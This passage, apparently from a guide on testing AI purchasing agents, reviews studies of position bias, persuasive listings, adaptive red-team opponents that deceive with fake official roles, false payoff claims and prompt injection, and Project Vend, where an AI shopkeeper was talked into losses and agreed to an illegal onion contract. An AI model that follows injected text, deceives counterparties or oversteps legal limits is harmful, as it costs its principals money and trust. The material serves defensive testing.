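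A tester can measure swap regret in a simulated game where the payoffs of every option are known. For each option the agent used, the tester finds the alternative that would have earned the most in the same rounds, then sums the gains from switching. The simulated opponent should change its behaviour partway through, as the broker does, because an agent can have low swap regret against a fixed opponent and still fail against one that plans ahead. The tester can also train an opponent to find its own schedule, which may reveal weaknesses that a hand-written one would miss.

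## Testing how the presentation of options changes what an agent buys

If an opponent can change what an agent buys by moving a listing up the page, it doesn't need to study how the agent learns. Marketplaces control the order and tags of their listings, and sellers write the descriptions. The portfolio tests described earlier showed that adding a worse third option can change a model's choice, but they presented the options only as numbers. Other researchers have tested agents on realistic shop pages, changing only how the page presents the same goods.

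### Putting a price on a tag

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop showing eight products in two rows of four. They took real Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, and made 500 versions of each page. In each version, they shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave tags to some of them at random. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a typical shopper.

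Chance decided which product got which tag, so a tag's effect can't come from the quality of the products that carry it. To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues gave each product $j$ a score $U_j$, which adds up a weight for each feature of the listing, including its position, its tags and the logarithm of its price. The chance that the agent buys product $j$ is then

$$P(\text{buy } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

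The "Overall Pick" tag, which marks a product that the marketplace recommends, has a weight of 1.060 for Claude Sonnet 4. This means the tag multiplies the odds that the agent buys a product by $e^{1.060} \approx 2.89$. If the agent had a 10% chance of buying a product without the tag (odds of 1 to 9), adding the tag would raise that chance to about 24%.

A tester can also ask what price rise would cancel the tag's effect. The weight on the logarithm of price is −1.623. If the seller multiplies the price by $\lambda$, the score doesn't change when

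$$1.060 - 1.623 \ln \lambda = 0$$

$$\lambda = e^{1.060/1.623} \approx 1.92$$

A seller with the tag could therefore raise a 20-dollar price to about 38 dollars without selling less to this agent. The same calculation gives a rise of 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough because about two thirds of the experiment's random price changes were between a 26% cut and a 35% rise, and the larger figures are right only if the formula holds well outside that range.

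### Raising the price until the agent gives up

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure the effect of a sentence in a product description as a price difference. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add one sentence to one of the descriptions. They then raise that product's price in steps until the model picks it only half the time. The percentage price difference at that point is the sentence's price equivalent. Each product has the sentence in half of the trials and appears first in half of them.

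Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, choosing between headphones, show why a tester needs the price as well as the choice rate:

| Type of sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Claim of very high sales | 100% | 12.9% |
| Claim that stock is running out | 95% | 1.6% |
| Same return rate, presented as a gain instead of a loss | 72% | 22.3% |

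At equal prices, the model chose the product with the neutral fact about as often as the one with the sales claim. But the neutral fact no longer swayed the model when the product cost 2% more, while the sales claim still did at 12% more. The gain framing persuaded the model less often than the scarcity claim, yet could offset a much larger price difference.

A sentence's price equivalent depends on how much price affects the model's choices, as well as on how much the sentence does. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with strong sales claims even when they cost more than twice as much. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%, so price had little effect on its choices. Testers should therefore always include a price test with no added sentence.

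Averaging over both product orders understates the effect of an expert recommendation for a seller who can pay to be listed first. For GPT-4o, the recommendation has a price equivalent of 19.8% overall, but 25.7% when the recommended product is listed first and 13.1% when it is listed second.

### Similar products make an agent look safer

The two methods give very different estimates of how much position is worth. Allouah and colleagues found that moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price rise of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first offset a price rise of at most 3.2% with the models whose choices depended on price.

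Most of the difference probably comes from whether the products are identical. When products differ only in price, even a small saving stands out. Allouah and colleagues also showed their agents eight identical products, one of them 1% cheaper, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the cheaper one only 0.5% of the time. When the products differed in other ways, the same model accepted a much higher price for one in the top row.

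Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found the same pattern with pairs of products. Being cheaper raised the chance of OpenAI's GPT-5 choosing a product by 24.5 percentage points when ratings could differ and by 75.5 points when they were equal. Testing only matched products will therefore underestimate what a counterparty could gain from position on a real page, where hotels differ.

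### Models favour different positions

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 clearly favoured the top row, but they differed on the best place within it. If all eight products were identical, an agent with no bias would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The weights that Allouah and colleagues estimated imply the following instead:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
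| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

A model update can reverse which row an agent favours. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. Its product choices changed too, and one fitness watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points. The official release's preference for the top row then nearly doubled between August and September 2025, although the prompt and the products stayed the same.

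The layout can also reverse a model's position bias. Allouah and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same products as a plain text list, and it strongly favoured the first. When Cherep and colleagues let the model open two product pages in separate tabs, it favoured the one it saw second. A builder can't assume that a bias measured on one shop's pages will run in the same direction on another's.

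Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials, using software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. They added short persuasive sentences of several types, including endorsements, sales claims, scarcity claims and special offers. The table gives the change in a product's chance, in percentage points:

| Model | Seen first, with equal ratings and prices | Persuasive sentence, original products | Persuasive sentence, with equal ratings and prices |
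|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +93 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −24 | +37 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −47 | +31 | +56 |
| GPT-5 | −5 | +13 | +53 |

GPT-4.1 Nano bought nearly everything from the first page it saw, so persuasive sentences could make little difference. Page order had no detectable effect on GPT-5, but persuasive sentences still changed its choices. Thirty people who chose between the original products changed their choices by only about 10 points in response to the sentences and 4 in response to order.

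Newer models can still show order effects. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested newer models on a different kind of purchase, the choice between software tools. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano picked the first about 72 points more often than the second. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59 points. Anyone deploying a later model should run these tests again.

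### When following a tag is reasonable

An agent can have good reason to respond to a tag. If a marketplace gives its "Overall Pick" tag to good products, the tag is evidence of quality, and the agents in the experiment had no way to know that it was assigned at random. Choosing "Sponsored" products less often is also sensible, since that tag shows only that somebody paid for the placement. The "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9% on the shop page, and to as little as 1.8% in the text list.

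Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as biased partly because they respond to ratings and prices more strongly than people do. But most principals would want an agent to choose the cheaper of two equally rated products, and would hardly mind if a best-seller claim decided between products that were otherwise tied. Such sentences are more worrying when they outweigh real differences, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4 with the original products.

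When GPT-4o chose a coffee machine, a recommendation from relevant experts influenced its choice as much as a price difference of about 22%. A recommendation from experts in an unrelated field had the effect of only a 2% difference. The model therefore took the experts' field into account, although it had no proof that either recommendation was genuine.

A preference for the gain framing has no such justification, because both descriptions gave the same return rate, so the preference can only be a response to wording. Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B) showed no preference between the two descriptions, so this weakness isn't common to all language models. A preference for certain positions is harder to judge, because a shop may put its best products first. But a belief that position signals quality wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 favoured the first column so strongly while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two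 middle ones.

Wang gives the clearest evidence that empty praise can lead agents to choose badly. AI agents often find tools, such as email senders, in public directories where each provider writes its own description. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini a task and a choice of two tools, and added praise with no checkable claims to one tool's description. Combining four kinds of praise raised the share of choices going to that tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a verifiable specification had about the same effect as adding a single superlative.

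Wang also tested praise for tools that couldn't do the job. If the praised tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. If the tool's numerical limit was too low, praise raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and for GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300-megabyte file and could choose between a tool that accepted files of up to 5 megabytes and one that accepted up to 2 gigabytes. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5-megabyte tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated the numerical limits from the other restrictions only after seeing the data, and the numerical results cover just a few kinds of task. Wang calls the main results provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases.

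Outside such cases, a changed choice doesn't prove that the buyer lost anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point about several studies of shopping agents. It also describes experiments with 2,012 people, in which Salvi and colleagues found that persuasive conversation with an AI made people more likely to choose e-books that had been randomly assigned as sponsored. The researchers found no significant decline in the share of people who kept their book rather than take a dollar. To show a loss, a tester needs menus where one option is worse by the principal's own standards, as in Wang's test of the tools that couldn't do the job.

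### When sellers and platforms adapt

Sellers can use AI to look for these effects. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a product's features and the sales of its competitors, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. They then repeated the test on the same 200 shuffled pages with the new title. On average, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but 6 of the 24 combinations of product category and buying agent showed a significant gain. The largest was 23.6 points, for a phone case.

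In that experiment, one seller made one change and nobody responded, whereas *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market where the sellers and the platform keep adapting. Six sellers learn by trial and error how heavily to optimize their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent place. The platform learns how much to weigh quality against the sellers' bids when ranking products, and which products to endorse. The buyer is a fixed formula, not a language model. It scores products higher for quality and low price, and adds a bonus for position, endorsements and optimized descriptions.

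Affonso measures consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compares it with a market where the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't manipulate:

| Who adapts in the simulation | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapt, buyers gain, because better sellers have higher profit margins and can spend more on optimizing their descriptions. Their products also appear at the top of the page, since the platform still ranks by quality. When the platform adapts too, it learns to sell the top places, where optimized descriptions work best, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. Affonso argues that competition law would be hard to apply to this result, because it is usually aimed at coordination and the platform and sellers never communicate.

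The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Affonso sets the position bonus using Claude Sonnet 4, which picked from the top row 77% of the time, and says that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. But the weights for Gemini imply that it would pick from the top row only about 59% of the time. The difference matters because position bias causes most of the harm in the simulation, with a loss of 29.4% on its own.

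In further simulations, Affonso fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped buyers slightly when bids accounted for up to 67% of the ranking, but cut consumer surplus by 69% when bids alone determined it. Affonso calls this a binary threshold, but tested no values between 67% and 100%. A platform might therefore seriously harm buyers well before it stops considering quality altogether.

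### Repairs and their measured effects

The simplest repair is to tell the agent to ignore position, and it hardly works. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, this instruction reduced the weight on the top row from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (They say that the change for Claude isn't statistically significant, but it is more than three standard errors by their own figures.)

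Telling the agent what the user wants works much better. Allouah and colleagues added to the same instruction that the user was price sensitive. Converted into prices, the effects of the top row and the "Overall Pick" tag changed as follows:

| Model | Top row, before | Top row, after | "Overall Pick", before | "Overall Pick", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +11% | +79% | 0% |
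| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +7% | +64% | +1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | −3% | +205% | +4% |

Much of the improvement for the top row comes from the agents giving more weight to price. Claude's weight on position fell by about half, while its weight on price more than tripled. Its weight on ratings also fell by more than half, so a principal who wants quality shouldn't claim to be price sensitive just to protect the agent from tags.

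Cherep and colleagues described other kinds of user to six models. When they said the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the recommendations had almost no effect. When they said the user valued them highly, the models followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A builder should therefore state how the principal would trade one thing against another, because a model given a preference by itself can ignore everything else.

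Warning agents that some tools came from commercial partners was less useful. When Wang gave five models this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promoted tool 12 points less often, but the warning had almost no effect on the others. A "Sponsored" label on the tool itself reduced its share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Removing every label from a page would therefore remove a useful warning as well as the endorsements.

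Removing sales language is safer than only putting the tools' numerical limits in separate fields. When the tool that couldn't do the job was praised and the limits were given in prose, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials. Putting the limits in separate fields raised this to 75%, and deleting the praise as well raised it to 88%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the fields alone didn't help, but deleting the praise added 13 percentage points. On ordinary web pages, extracting each product's features first, as suggested earlier to prevent cycles, would also remove the praise.

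Shuffling the listings stops a platform from selling the best position, but the agent still favours whichever product lands there. The builder can protect the principal by showing the agent the same products in several orders and checking whether its choice changes. GPT-5.4-mini picked the first of two identical tools about 86% of the time, so asking in both orders would usually give two different answers. When the answers differ, the program can treat the tools as tied and choose the cheaper one.

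None of these repairs checks whether a description is true. In one of Wang's exploratory tests, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise lowered its share by only 2 points. The agents neither rewarded the added claims for being checkable nor penalized them for being false. A false number in a structured field could mislead an agent as effectively as praise does, so the builder needs to confirm any limit that the purchase depends on.

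## Testing an agent against counterparties who adapt for profit

Most of the tests so far use tactics that a researcher wrote in advance. A real seller can drop a message that fails, try another, and keep whichever earns the most. Passing a fixed test therefore shows only that an agent resists the tactics in that test.

### An opponent that searches for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built an opponent that improves by trial and error and learns nothing from each game except how much it earned. The opponent is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it plays against a target agent whose instructions stay the same. The search changes only the opponent's prompt:

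1. Start with a plain prompt that explains the game and asks the model to maximize its own payoff.
2. Write three variants of each prompt in the pool.
3. Play several games with each variant against the target, and average the opponent's earnings.
4. Keep the four variants that earned the most and go back to step 2, for five rounds in all.

The search therefore tries at most 60 prompts, few enough for any seller to run. It uses no attack labels and no second model to judge the conversation. Wang and colleagues then played 20 games with the original prompt and 20 with the best one.

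The results exclude games in which a player's output contained no valid move. They include games with lies and fake instructions, because those don't break the rules. The results therefore measure how far an opponent could steer a player's valid choices, but not the losses a garbled order might cause a principal.

In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 points, and making a deal costs each of them 30. An even split leaves both with 20, and both get 0 if they never agree. A player that accepts less than 30 points therefore makes a dominated choice, since it could have refused. The table gives average earnings per game:

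| Target agent | Opponent, before the search | Opponent, after the search | Target, after the search | Target, after the repair described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

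GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 in every game, although the deal cost it 30. GPT-5.2's average is misleadingly good because it includes games that ended without a deal. Any deal gives the two players 40 points between them after costs, and they averaged only 26, so they must have agreed in just 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points in each of those 13, more than MiniMax-M2.5 lost per deal.

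The search also raised the opponent's earnings against every target in the other three games. One was a sealed-bid auction in which the winner paid its own bid and the item was worth 30 to both players. The opponent's average profit rose from 4–15 to 17–29, depending on the target. In another game, the target sold computer time that cost it 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer, and five of the six targets lost money on average. In the last game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each, and GPT-OSS-120B paid for the whole project every time.

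### The tactics and the repair

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by wording and found several kinds of deception. The opponent posed as an official in charge of the game, threatened penalties for haggling, or gave a false account of how the payoffs worked. In the auction, it suggested that both players bid low, but then it bid higher. Other messages were ordinary bargaining, such as asking for the seller's lowest price or offering an even split.

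According to the paper, the opponent didn't rely mainly on prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the agent. But the paper lists fake instructions among the opponent's tactics in all four games. A filter for such text would probably have prevented some losses, though not those caused by a false deadline or a made-up budget limit.

To repair each target model, the researchers took the games where it did worst, had it turn them into a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. Against the same opponent, all six targets then made a profit on average in the bargaining game, but each still earned less than half of the 20 points an even split would have given it.

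Testing a repaired agent against the same opponent is easy, because the rules came from that opponent's tactics. Wang and colleagues say that most of the repaired agents also did well against new opponents found by rerunning the search, while a minority needed more rounds of repair. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures. A builder should therefore rerun the search after every repair and measure what the new opponent earns.

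The agent knew its own costs, so ordinary code could have prevented all the losses in the bargaining game by refusing any offer below 30 points. The opponent could then offer 31, so this rule wouldn't secure a fair share. It also wouldn't help in the auction, where the targets lost out by bidding too little.

The target in these tests doesn't learn from one game to the next, so an agent that does learn also needs the swap-regret test described earlier.

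### Markets where both sides use agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project mostly from Microsoft, simulated a whole market, with up to 100 agents for customers and 300 for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything they asked for.

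Every model chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues say this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but in one of their tests GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so a test of listing order alone would have missed their preference for first offers.

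A preference for the first offer probably hurt customers in the full market, although it would do no harm if all the offers were equally good. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses made a poor offer more likely to arrive first. A builder can remove the advantage of replying first by having code hold all offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, in random order.

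The researchers also had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or popularity and warnings about competitors, while others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. Prompt injection often redirected every payment by GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen3 model to the dishonest business. But these businesses used the same text throughout, so even Sonnet 4.5's result is weak evidence that it would resist a seller that keeps rewriting its description until it works.

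An agent can also do badly against an honest counterparty that bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this in 2026 with a week-long market for its San Francisco staff, where Claude agents bought and sold on their behalf. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Some agents used Claude Opus and others the weaker Claude Haiku. On average, the Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price, but the people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

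### Showing a bidder what each bid leads to

An agent can also bid badly when nobody is trying to mislead it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the others do. If an item is worth $30 to an agent that bids $25, and the best rival bid is $27, the agent misses the chance to buy it for $27. If the agent bids $35 and the best rival bid is $33, it pays $3 more than the item is worth to it.

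Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 (27B). The models tended to bid too low. Their written plans often followed a strategy that makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. The researchers then added different explanations to the prompt and measured how far the bids were from the item's value, in dollars:

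| Text added to the prompt | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of payoffs: the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid; anyone else pays nothing | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| A request to consider what the rivals will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |

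The tree also includes a statement that the bid doesn't set the price, which may explain part of the improvement. The tree's effect is statistically significant when tested alone (p = 0.017), but not at the usual 5% level after correction for all twenty prompts in the study (p = 0.068).

Asking the agents to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but had no reliable effect on the bids (p = 0.81). Claude and Gemma improved slightly, while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Testers should therefore judge agents by their bids. A tester who read only the plans would have thought this prompt worked, and might have missed the benefit of the tree, which hardly changed how often the plans stated the payment rule.

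Changing the auction format also helped. When the price rose in steps and the agent only had to decide whether to stay in or drop out, Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50.

A bidding error usually costs less than its size. Suppose the item is worth 30 dollars to the agent, and two rivals each bid their true value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49 dollars. On average, bidding 1.29 dollars too low then costs the agent about 2 cents, bidding 3.20 dollars too low costs about 12 cents, and bidding 15 dollars too low costs about 1.87 dollars. Some of the models' bids were 10 to 20 dollars off, so a tester should report the largest errors as well as the average.

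These explanations have to come from the principal's own software, because giving a false account of the payoffs was one of the tactics that worked for the opponent in Wang and colleagues' study. The advice to bid the true value also depends on an honest auctioneer. A dishonest one could see a bid of 30 dollars and invent a rival bid of 29. The four models are old, and Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models already bid close to the true value, which leaves little to improve.

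### An AI shopkeeper with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

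The customers could make the shop lose money just by sending Claudius chat messages. They talked it into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes, quoted prices without doing any research, and sold them at a loss. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost 15 dollars online. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius said it would end the codes, but it offered them again within days.

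For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also changed how the shop worked:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item.
- It had a web browser for comparing suppliers and prices.
- Its instructions told it to check the price and delivery time before quoting either.
- It could collect payment before ordering an item.
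- A second agent acted as chief executive and approved its financial decisions.

Weeks when the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but the evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. The models also improved, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Under the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks this is because both ran on the same model.

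Both agents were also ready to agree in advance on a price of 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds of onions. They had found wholesale prices of 50 to 80 cents. If the price rose above 65 cents, the shop would have paid the customer the difference, which at 80 cents would have been 60 dollars. The chief executive cancelled the plan after an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions, and they also found ways to get goods for free.

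### What simulations and single cases can show

In a simulation, the tester can change one thing and repeat the same deal many times. This let Zhu and colleagues see that one prompt improved the bids while another changed only the plans. But the tester also chooses the goods, the rules and what the counterparty can do, so a simulation can miss failures that fall outside those choices. For example, the four games in *Profit is the Red Team* would not have revealed that an agent might agree to an illegal contract for onions.

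Project Vend shows what real customers tried without a script. It can't show how often another shop would suffer the same losses, because it covered only one shop, whose customers were unusually keen to test it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a trial in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents. They likewise point out that a single example proves a weakness exists, but even many examples don't measure how common it is.

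Showing that an agent rarely loses money takes far more games than showing that it can. If an agent loses money in none of 20 independent games, it could still lose in up to 14% of games, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 games without a loss, and the result would apply only to the same opponent and the same kind of game. A sensible order is to search for failures with an adaptive opponent, then measure how often they happen, and then move to real purchases small enough that the principal can afford to lose the money.

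### Limits on what an agent may spend

A spending cap doesn't require anyone to foresee the counterparty's tactic. In Project Deal, no agent could spend more than its owner's 100 dollars, however badly it bargained. None of these studies compares agents with and without a cap, so the case for caps rests on the arithmetic of limiting what an agent can spend. How well a cap works depends on what it counts as spending.

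A spending cap needs to cover the total paid to one counterparty over a period, because a cap on each purchase wouldn't stop the hotel broker from the money-pump example, who charges only 1 dollar per swap. If the agent can pay a broker at most 20 dollars a day in fees, the broker can take no more than that, however fast the software trades. A broker with several accounts could take more, so the principal also needs a cap on the agent's total spending. That cap should count what the agent might owe as well as what it pays.

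Spending caps also can't prevent losses on the sale of stock that has already arrived. Claudius, for example, lost money by selling the metal cubes too cheaply. An agent that sells needs a minimum price for each item, which ordinary code can calculate from the item's cost. Refunds, credits and free goods should count towards a cap too, since the shop's refunds tripled when its discounts fell.

Independent valuation can catch a bad deal that is within the cap. The closest evidence is from the second phase of Project Vend, where Claudius could see its costs and had to research prices before quoting them. The chief executive's leniency shows why the valuation shouldn't come from the same model. It should also use information that the counterparty can't edit, such as the principal's purchase records or prices from unrelated sellers.

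Human approval is harder to assess. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases, but they didn't test this. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius couldn't pay for stock itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. That protected purchases but not discounts and refunds, which the chief executive approved. Someone who knew the law did stop the onion contract, but only because they happened to see the conversation.

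Approval also takes time, so most firms would require it only above a certain amount. That threshold should apply to the combined total of related orders, since a seller could otherwise split a large order into several small ones. The person approving a deal may still not recognize a bad price. Participants in Project Deal didn't clearly notice prices that were more than a tenth worse, so an approver needs to see what similar items have sold for as well as the offer.
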